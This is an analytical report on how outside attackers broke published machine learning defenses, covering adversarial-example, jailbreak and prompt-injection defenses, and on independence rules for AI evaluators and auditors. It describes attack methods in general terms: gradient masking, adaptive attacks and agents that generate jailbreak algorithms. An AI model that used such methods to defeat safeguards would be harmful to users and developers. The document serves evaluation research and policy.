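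An evaluator can estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two laboratories' findings, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If both tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate would not include a leak like the one in Infineon's chips, because neither laboratory would have thought to look for it.

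## What outsiders found when they attacked published machine learning defenses

Outsiders rarely learn how many flaws a Common Criteria laboratory missed, because the product's design and most of the laboratory's work stay private. Machine learning researchers publish how their defenses work and often release the code, so anyone can attack a defense again and compare the result with the authors' own. In most of these re-tests, the defense was much weaker than its authors had reported.

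### Image classifiers

The first large re-tests involved *adversarial examples*, images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier misread them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked ten published methods for detecting such images and got past all ten. They designed their attacks to fool the classifier and the detector together, as any attacker who knew about the detector would. Wagner had led the source code review in California's voting machine study ten years earlier.

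In 2018 the two of them and Anish Athalye examined defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They covered all nine that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the model but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on *gradient masking*, a count that *MUTEN* (2021) also cites. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly. The two that didn't rely on gradient masking held up roughly as claimed.

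Gradient masking can lead a developer who tests a defense honestly to conclude that it works when it doesn't. The usual attack computes the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. It then nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. A defense can disrupt this calculation, for instance by adding randomness or a step that the gradient can't pass through. The developer then sees the attack fail, but images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who works around the obstacle can find them.

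By 2020 many developers knew they were supposed to test their defenses with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences to illustrate a range of strategies. The team circumvented all thirteen, although the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein took nearly the opposite approach that year with *AutoAttack*, which runs four standard attacks with no settings to tune, so the tester doesn't have to study the defense. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points. A model that loses ten points may still be useful, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the defense was broken.

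Researchers have since repeated the mistake in neighboring fields. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) re-tested nine defenses meant to stop an attacker from reconstructing faces in a model's training data. They changed only ordinary settings of the standard attack. Against a defense called NegLS, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. The largest increases were among the defenses with the best published scores, as expected if those scores partly reflected weaknesses in the original attack.

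### Language models

Language model defenses mostly address two problems. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping that a model working for someone else will follow them. Researchers usually measure a defense by the *attack success rate*, where lower is better.

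In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They followed each original paper's test procedure, sometimes adding a benchmark, and used whichever of their attacks seemed most likely to work. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

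| How the defense works | Defenses | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
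| Uses a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; against Data Sentinel, the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that the fixed attacks in a public benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

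The attackers used a great deal of computing because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail at all. Their figures therefore overstate the danger from a casual attacker, and the attackers accept that detectors help block unsophisticated attempts. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defenses by hand. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, though the participants had the advantage of numbers.

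Other re-tests found smaller gaps. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and others bypassed eight prompt injection defenses in 2025, each more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the average attack success rate against existing defenses rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. The paper promotes a rival defense, so its authors had a reason to make existing ones look bad. Even so, their adaptive attacks succeeded no more than 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, all of which did far worse against Nasr's team. The two groups used different models, but the comparison suggests that calling an attack "adaptive" is a better description of the attacker's intention than of the test's strength.

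Developers still decide which attacks to report. *APEX* (2026), which describes a defense for AI agents that use tools, reports an attack success rate of 0% on two benchmarks. On a third, an adaptive attack did little better than the ordinary ones, so the authors left it out of their reported adaptive tests. They disclosed this and warned against generalizing from it. The attack may have added little because it was a poor one for that model or because the defense is good, but the paper gives no figures to help readers decide which.

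### The attackers' own ties

The developers neither chose nor paid these attackers, most of whom were independent by IEEE's three tests. The attackers were more clearly separate from the developers than any laboratory is under Common Criteria or FIPS 140, though no rules required this.

Some of the attackers had ties to the defenses they tested. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the lead attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*, had helped develop StruQ. *The Attacker Moves Second* cites another of its attackers, Sander Schulhoff, for Prompt Sandwiching. Several attackers worked for Google, which makes Model Armor. These ties would matter more if the attacks had been less successful, but they broke each of the three defenses more than 90% of the time.

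The attackers' impartiality is harder to establish. Nasr and colleagues earned a place at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference, with their twelve breaks. Attackers at AI companies may also gain from exposing flaws in rivals' products, or may want to use the defenses themselves, in which case ISO/IEC would probably call them second parties.

Error independence looks weakest. Carlini took part in the re-tests of 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2025, and Florian Tramèr in the last two, so these studies are weaker evidence than four unconnected ones would be. Croce and Hein, and the Dartmouth team that re-tested privacy defenses, were outside this group and reached similar conclusions.

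### Which defenses get attacked

The re-tests can't establish what share of all published defenses is weak, because attackers choose their targets. Breaking a famous defense attracts more attention, and a defense that looks suspicious is more likely to fail. An attacker who breaks twelve of fifteen defenses can also publish only the twelve successes.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how few defenses anyone re-tests. It counts more than thirty peer-reviewed image defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The team searched ten years of preprints with a deliberately loose filter and found 1,652 papers that might propose such a defense, though many probably don't. They confirmed 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code, but after a few hours' work on each, they could get the code from only 46 papers to run, usually because software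 was outdated or instructions were missing. A developer who hides nothing can therefore still escape attack by not maintaining the code.

Academic incentives add to the problem. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so published attacks tend to break eight to thirteen defenses at once and reveal a new kind of failure. Researchers may never attack an obscure defense with an ordinary flaw, so the lack of a published break may only mean that nobody tried.

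The 2018 study is less affected by selection bias because it took every defense of a certain kind from one conference. Two of the nine defenses (22%) held up. With so few cases, the true share among similar defenses could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 60%. That range includes the 10% used in the earlier illustrations, but also much higher shares.

### AI agents that break defenses

Automation could reduce the selection problem, because software can attack defenses that no researcher would bother with. *AutoAdvExBench* tests this by giving an AI agent a paper and its code and asking for a working attack. In early 2025 the best agent succeeded on 21% of the real defenses. In the updated benchmark, an ensemble of agents reached 37%. The ensemble reached 87% on versions that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises, so messy research code was evidently a large part of the difficulty.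 All these agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models would presumably do better.

*Claudini* (2026) had agents invent better attack algorithms rather than attack one defense directly. They started from a library of more than 30 existing algorithms. The new algorithms, which the agents developed on unrelated models, succeeded every time against the large version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the success rate rose from 48% to 80%.

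An agent has no career to advance and no friends among the developers, but its independence is limited. Whoever runs it decides how long it works and which results to publish, and its errors may resemble those of human attackers. Most of the progress in *Claudini* came from recombining known methods, and agents without the full library did much worse. The two best agents ran on models from different companies, Anthropic and Moonshot, and separately arrived at the same main idea. Two agents with different owners may therefore tend to overlook the same flaw, as two laboratories do.

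### Independence or effort

Outside attackers differed from the developers in several ways. They usually had more practice at breaking defenses, some had far more computing power, and they wanted the attack to work. None of the re-tests changed only one of these factors, so we can't tell how much of the gap between reported and re-tested robustness comes from independence.

Some of the evidence points to effort and skill rather than independence. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), 13% of attacks on the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded when the attacking agents could query it 150 times, and 34% succeeded at their full budget, with no change in anyone's independence. AutoAttack lowered nearly every figure without requiring insight into the defense, and a developer could have run it in-house and got the same result. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues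 (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that later testers often exposed flawed defenses with standard attacks that already existed when the developers published.

Google's tests of its own model come closest to separating the two explanations. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried three kinds of attack against eight defenses on Gemini 2.0. They tested each defense with injections developed against the undefended model (the fixed attack) and with injections developed against the defended one (the adaptive attack). The adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations, and Google published the result.

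Seven members of that team also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they mostly attacked defenses built by outsiders. They reported serious weaknesses both in that study and in their tests of their employer's model, so skilled insiders can evidently find flaws and report them.

This is an imperfect test of developers judging their own inventions, though, because seven of the eight defenses came from outside papers or built on them. The team could reject one of these without admitting a failure of its own. Google also faces consequences if Gemini leaks a user's data, so its incentives differ from those of a graduate student with a conference deadline.

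The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed attack in eight combinations. An attacker who knows the defense can always fall back on the fixed attack, so a properly run adaptive attack should never do much worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave their attack algorithms misleading feedback, as gradient masking does. If so, the defense disrupted the attack in those cases but did not necessarily make the model safer.

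*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) is the best recent example of an outsider confirming a developer's figures, but its attack wasn't a very hard test. It re-tested Progent, which restricts what an agent's tools may do instead of trying to make the model ignore bad instructions. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, within the 0.5–4.2% that Progent's developers had reported for their own adaptive attacks. But the ordinary attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, so the adaptive attack was the weaker of the two. The paper describes the adaptive attack as a single hand-written template and the result as suggestive. Progent may well be sound, since a rule outside the model is harder to get around with a prompt than the model itself.

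Expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough to find the flaws in one's own defense. Wagner, who helped break ten detectors in 2017 and seven conference defenses in 2018, also coauthored StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Attack methods improved after those two papers appeared, which may fully explain why the defenses were later broken. People may also search their own work less thoroughly, however skilled they are.

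Effort and skill probably explain most of the gap, and independence probably matters mainly because it affects when people stop trying new attacks. A developer whose attack fails has the result needed for the paper and can start writing, while an outsider whose attack fails has nothing to publish and tries something else. An experiment could test this by giving equally skilled teams the same defense and computing budget, then paying some teams if they break the defense and others if it passes.

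### When the outsider was wrong

A motive to find breaks can also make attackers too quick to believe they have found one. In November 2024 Jie Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and a fourth researcher attacked a *self-ensemble*, an image classifier that combines predictions from several of its layers and from copies of the image at several resolutions. Its developers, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, had reported 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in a hundred categories. The attackers reported reducing it almost to zero.

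Fort got inconsistent results when he tried to reproduce the attack, so he looked through the attackers' private code. He describes the error he found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The rules allowed the attack to change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and kept within the limit in each one, but every round started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original, so the changes could add up to 160. In one of Fort's examples they reached 83, and the picture is obviously damaged.

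Zhang agreed with this diagnosis in December 2024, and Tramèr apologized publicly two days later. The attackers then corrected their paper, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), acknowledged the bug and thanked Fort. With the limit properly enforced, their attack reduces robust accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, and from 62% to 11% on the easier CIFAR-10.

So the first claim was wrong, but the defense was still much weaker than reported. When Fort attacked the model himself within the limit, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed above 20% in preliminary results. That is consistent with the attackers' 14%, because he used a stronger version of the model than the public demonstration they had attacked. He also argues that some "successful" attacks shouldn't count, because a lecture audience misread two of the altered images in the same way as the model. Two images and a short list of possible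 answers are weak evidence for changing the standard, but he is right that an alteration that also fools people is a different kind of failure.

The developer was a good person to check the outsiders' work because he had the strongest reason to find their mistake. He could find it because he had access to their code and the rule they had broken was easy to measure. An equally careless attack on a language model would be harder to catch, since researchers haven't agreed on how much an attacker may change a piece of text.

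Bugs can also make a defense look too strong. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. One widely used attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. An independent tester who installed the wrong library could certify a weak model in good faith. Nobody is likely to catch this kind of error, since the developer has no reason to complain.

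### What leaderboards standardize

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and others launched in 2020, addresses some of these problems for image classifiers. It ranks models on the same images, with the same limit on changes to the pixels, using AutoAttack as the standard test. Developers therefore can't pick an easy attack or a convenient set of images. This removes much of the tester's discretion, as scripted tests do for cryptographic algorithms. Many of the models are available for download, so outsiders can rerun the tests.

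The leaderboard covers only what its test can measure. It restricts entries that use randomness, block gradients or run an optimization while classifying, because AutoAttack may give misleading results for them. This is sensible, but it leaves out many of the designs that most need an adaptive attack. AutoAttack alone can overstate a defense's robustness. The self-ensemble kept 48% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, but only 14% under the corrected adaptive attack. RobustBench does accept lower figures from outside attackers, which helps if someone produces them.

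A ranking also provides little evidence about systems it doesn't include. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques more than ten years old to fool six commercial models that interpret images, with success rates of 22% to 100%.

Tests of language model defenses are harder to standardize. Schwinn and colleagues point out that image researchers had agreed limits on the attacker, clear criteria for success, and mostly open models. Language model researchers often have none of these. They may need a second model to judge whether the target model's answer is harmful, and a company that runs either model can change it without notice.

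A leaderboard of fixed prompt injections could rank models in the wrong order. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with injections written in advance and then with up to 64 attempts that adapted to the agent's responses. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.59% of tasks against Kimi K2 and 2.05% against Sonnet 5, so Kimi K2 looked safer. The adaptive attacks succeeded on 95% of tasks against Kimi K2, the highest rate of the seven agents, and 31% against Sonnet 5, the lowest.

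## Independence rules written for AI evaluators

Outsiders who broke published machine learning defenses needed no one's approval, because the papers and often the code were public. Testing a commercial AI model in depth usually requires the company's permission, and sometimes access to its computers and unpublished documents. Rules about the relationship between evaluators and AI companies are only a few years old. Most apply to companies that build *frontier* models, meaning those no more than about a year behind the best available, and none binds researchers who publish defenses.

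Two documents supply much of the detail. AEF-1 (2025), from the AI Evaluator Forum, lists minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Eight American and British organizations founded the forum, including the testing group METR. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, describes what a whole auditing profession might look like. Miles Brundage and Conrad Stosz, the lead author of AEF-1, worked on both documents, so the two are not independent opinions. Many of the other contributors work for evaluators. They know from experience how developers obstruct evaluators, but they also stand to gain if companies have to hire evaluators.

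### Which rules are law

The European Union's AI Act lets developers assess their own systems for most uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Developers of biometric systems may do the same if they follow official standards. Otherwise they must use a *notified body*, an outside assessor approved by a national government. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment, which often involves a notified body.

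A notified body must be independent of the developer, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the developer's competitors. The last condition closes a gap in Common Criteria, under which a laboratory's parent company may be the vendor's rival. Neither the body nor its staff may help to design or market the systems they assess, or do consultancy that could conflict with their judgment. The developer still chooses the notified body, but must declare that it hasn't applied to another one, and notified bodies must tell each other about refusals. Together, these two rules work somewhat like a register of failed attempts that the public can't read.

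The act also requires high-risk systems to withstand manipulation, and it names adversarial examples and poisoned training data. In most cases it lets the developer decide whether the system meets this requirement. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI in products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

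Different rules apply to general-purpose models. Their developers can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that they must also give these evaluators adequate access, information and time. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts, which takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Draft rules for such tests would allow access to the model's weights and to everything the company lets its own employees see. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, called this a meaningful step.

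Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which from January 2028 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. Since the developer commissions the audit, it will presumably choose and pay the auditor, as vendors do under Common Criteria. The auditor checks compliance, so whether anyone tests the company's safeguards by attacking them will probably depend on what the company has promised to do.

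In September 2026, California created a state designation for evaluators under SB 813. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator can earn the designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use a designated evaluator. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would license assessment organizations through the Department of Commerce and require large developers to undergo an assessment by one of them every six months.

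ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, covers bodies that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its procedures for developing and using AI responsibly. It builds on general rules for certifiers of management systems. Those rules forbid certifiers to sell consultancy on management systems, and normally bar anyone who advised a client from working on that client's audits for at least two years. They are firm compared with the rules in Common Criteria. But the certificate covers how a company manages AI, and a certifier can issue one without anyone attacking a model to test it.

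Developers prefer to decide for themselves when outsiders should test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" to confirm the company's claims, bring in independent methods or add expertise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of arranging outside stress tests of its safeguards if it decides a deployment warrants them. The reviewers scored the company's commitment to having outsiders replicate its evaluations at 25%.

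Governments' own testing institutes have concentrated on method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Kenya and the EU, wrote its best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators, but the guidance covers only automated evaluations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes these as repeatable tests scored without direct human judgment, often by another language model. Attacks designed for one particular defense don't fit that format well.

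| Rule | Force | Does it reach resistance to attack? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding once the duties apply | Yes, though the developer usually judges its own system |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the act | Yes, including whether safeguards survive jailbreaks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from 2028 | Probably only where the company's own commitments do |
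| California SB 813 | Binds evaluators that want the designation | Depends on what the client asks for |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Voluntary | No, it concerns management |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | It can apply to any evaluation, including one of safeguards |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal | Yes, it calls for strong attacks on safeguards |
| International network's guidance | Voluntary | Only through tests that software can run and score |

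### Ties to the developer

Brundage and colleagues do not accept a company's internal audit department as independent enough, even if separate from the product teams. This rule is stricter than IEC 61508, which lets a sufficiently separate part of the same company assess the most dangerous systems. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

Shares are harder to deal with because many of the people who understand frontier AI own some, and someone who has just left a private AI company might be unable to sell theirs. A lead auditor may not directly hold shares in the company under audit, but other team members may if they disclose them. AEF-1 likewise requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Disclosure is better than silence, but the tie remains and readers have to guess how much it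 mattered.

An evaluator can also depend on whoever supplies the computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the network of government institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across the cases, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure had partial independence at most.

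That finding is close to true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to keep testing without a provider's approval as part of independence. It still points to a form of dependence that IEEE's three kinds of independence don't quite cover. An evaluator can have its own managers, budget and methods and still have to stop work if a developer withdraws free use of its model.

### Advice and assessment

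Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, but their own process mixes the two a little. An auditor recommends fixes, which the company may make before the results come out, and can carry lessons from one developer to the next. An auditor who recommended a filter last year may have to decide this year whether it works.

This is much like the help FIPS 140 laboratories give vendors, and there is a good case for it, because a developer that learns about a flaw early can fix it before it harms users. But if the published report describes only the repaired system, readers can't tell how weak the first version was, which would help them judge the company's next system.

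The rule could soon matter in practice. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has worked with Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture's main business is consulting, including helping companies adopt AI, so its evaluators may have colleagues whose income depends on customers trusting the models. Assigning separate staff to evaluation and consulting would be enough under most Common Criteria schemes, but it is less clear that this would satisfy a rule requiring a strict boundary between the two.

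### Who pays

An evaluator's pay must not depend on the result, according to both AEF-1 and Brundage and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues add that this isn't enough, because the evaluator still wants the next contract. They note that a common test in other fields is whether one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

Those limits would be hard to apply to frontier AI. An auditor would need at least ten clients paying about the same to meet a 10% limit, and at least seven to meet a 15% limit. There may not be that many frontier developers looking for an auditor. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. An auditor that took on one such job would need at least $10 million in annual fees to stay within the 10% limit, which is a lot for a specialist group of 20 people.

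They suggest that the limit might have to be higher, or that auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI. The second option seems better, since raising the limit would permit the dependence that the limit was supposed to prevent. Large accounting firms could easily meet even the 10% limit, but they are also the firms most likely to sell consulting.

The alternative is to have someone other than the developer pay. Brundage and colleagues list several candidates:

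- insurers;
- a fund that a regulator administers;
- businesses that use the models in regulated or high-stakes work;
- a levy on the whole industry.

They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention but don't recommend either, because there is so little evidence. The best test of changing who pays the auditor is still the pollution audit experiment in Gujarat, which changed several other things at the same time. Insurers have a reason to pay for accurate audits only when they cover the loss, and some have begun to exclude harm from AI.

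Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. This would stop any single company from rewarding a lenient evaluator. But the forum's members are the companies the evaluators would test, and all of them might prefer lenient ones. Pooling the money helps much less if those companies also influence who receives it.

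For large developers, cost is a weak objection to any of these plans. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold. Agreeing on who should control the money has been harder. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and in November Kalkar and colleagues still listed financial independence among the recurring questions.

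Some evaluators already refuse to rely on fees. METR, for example, is funded by donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. It does accept access to models and free use of them from the companies it assesses, which may be worth as much to an evaluator as money. A developer that disliked a report could delay access to its next model.

### Freedom to choose methods and publish

Of AEF-1's conditions, those on method probably matter most for testing a defense. As Adan and colleagues summarize them, an evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the system, and ideally access to its internals. It also needs enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results. An adaptive attacker needs roughly the same things. A larger budget made the agent attacks on Gemini 4 Argon much more successful, so a developer can make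 the results look better by limiting an evaluator's queries.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own metrics and widen the scope if they find something unexpected. They also want auditors to write down their questions and criteria before seeing results. This limits auditors' freedom a little, since an auditor who has promised to report one measurement can't quietly switch to a more dramatic one. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, and its objections go into the record. Fort's discovery of the bug in an attack on his own defense is a good argument for giving the company the right to respond.

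Security makes these freedoms awkward to exercise. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses contracts for such arrangements. It suggests security measures such as company-managed devices and activity logs, but warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't monitor. These aims conflict because a log that would reveal an evaluator stealing a model could also show the developer which attack the evaluator is about to try.

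Kalkar and colleagues say that tensions over publishing findings threaten the independence of the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Their paper comes partly from organizations that do evaluations, so it gives the view of competitors as well as outsiders. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and let the company publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

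One reason for that caution is that a full account of how to get around a safeguard could help criminals. But the developer still writes the version that most relying parties will read. An auditor can honestly call a summary fair and still wish it had opened with the worst finding. Under Common Criteria, the certifier posts the public report, so the vendor has less control over emphasis. AEF-1 offers a partial remedy by calling for disclosure of who did the evaluation, what it covered, and any limits on access or publication, so readers can at least see when the evaluator wasn't free to say everything.

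### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four *AI Assurance Levels*, or AALs:

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can see | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Responses from several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals of the main systems, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Cooling-off periods, income from several clients, disclosed terms |
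| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their training data, and any decision or process | Several accredited auditors, whom the developer may not pay |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Separately chosen teams with no shared dependencies, probably with government involvement |

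The AALs mostly describe how much an auditor sees and how little it takes on trust. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says and looks for glaring problems. An AAL-4 auditor should be able to detect a company that is deliberately hiding a model. IEC 61508 grades how independent the assessor must be of the designers. Every AAL requires an outside auditor, so independence from the company varies much less across the AALs.

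The independence rules tighten as the levels rise, and AAL-4 guards against shared errors by requiring teams that have no dependencies in common. But Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. The developer may therefore pay for any audit that is currently practical. Independence is arguably most important at AAL-1, because the audit depends so heavily on the auditor's willingness to doubt what the company tells it.

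An AAL-1 pass would also be weak evidence that safeguards resist attack. The auditor does limited red-teaming and should notice basic failures, but isn't expected to find weaknesses that take sophisticated methods to expose. At AAL-2 the auditor can switch off each safeguard to see what it contributes, and attacks the system at length, which is much closer to the work that broke the published defenses.

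A pass at any level may not last long. Developers often update models and filters, and Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding about one version should not carry over to the next without review. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. FIPS 140 certificates also cover a single version, but cryptographic modules change far more slowly than chatbots.

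### Who checks the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues take as their model for oversight the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An equivalent for AI would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its board would need substantial representation from outside the AI and auditing industries.

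The accounting board found deficiencies in about 40% of the audits it reviewed for 2022, two decades after it began work. A critic could conclude that inspection hasn't made auditors careful, but a defender could reply that nobody would know about these deficiencies without the board, whereas any deficiencies in the work of most Common Criteria laboratories remain unknown.

One proposed check is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would expose an auditor who barely did the work. Small differences between the results are harder to interpret, because AI systems can respond differently to the same input. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an evaluator therefore can't run a test once and call the system verified. If the second auditor breaks a safeguard that the first couldn't, it may have been more skillful or just lucky.

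Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. But auditors who overlook the same flaws will agree too, as the evaluators of Infineon's chips did.

Under the paper's proposal, evaluators would set up an accreditation program themselves until governments act. That may be the only way to start quickly, since few other people could write the exam. The first accreditors would then probably be friends, colleagues or competitors of the people they accredit.

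### Too few people without ties

The most serious practical objection to these rules is that they would exclude many qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time at the specialized non-profits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Many other experts work or have worked for AI developers, or own shares in them.

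If strict rules excluded a skilled evaluator with a tie to the developer, and an unskilled evaluator without one took over, more weak systems would pass, as in the invented example at the start. So the objection has some force, and a rule that suits accountants could do harm in a field this small.

One answer is to limit what people with ties may do. Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee of an AI company work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, while someone without such ties leads the audit and takes responsibility for it. That keeps the expertise available. But a lead auditor who knows less than the subcontractor may not notice if the subcontractor goes easy on a former employer, and could end up leading the audit in name only. To address this, Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which one study found had improved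 financial audits in the United Kingdom.

They would also enlarge the pool. Graduate students and professors have many of the necessary skills and could train as part-time auditors. Accounting and law firms could supply auditing experience and hire specialists for the technical work. Companies such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs already test safeguards for jailbreaks. Academics aren't always independent, though. Some depend on developers for grants or computing, and a student may hope to work for the company whose model they are attacking.

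Legal protection could bring in evaluators who have no contract with the developer. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work. A researcher who probes a model's safeguards may lose their account or face a lawsuit. A *safe harbor*, a promise not to punish good-faith research, would remove much of that risk. It would cost far less than an audit, and developers couldn't shop for a lenient researcher. But these researchers would still see only what an ordinary user sees.

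The EU code handles the shortage in the simplest way, by excusing a developer that looks for a qualified independent evaluator and can't find one. Some exception is hard to avoid while evaluators are so scarce, but this one gives a developer that would rather not be tested a reason to search less thoroughly and to define "qualified" strictly.

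## Which rules carry over to machine learning defenses

Skilled outsiders are too scarce to attack every machine learning defense, so a rule that takes up their time needs a better justification than that aviation or cryptography has a similar one. The argument from precedent has five premises:

1. Developers' own tests overstate how robust their defenses are.
2. Part of the overstatement comes from incentives or blind spots that separation removes.
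3. Outsiders can get enough skill, access and motive to do better.
4. Everyone agrees on the threat and on what counts as a pass.
5. The result stays true of the system that people actually use.

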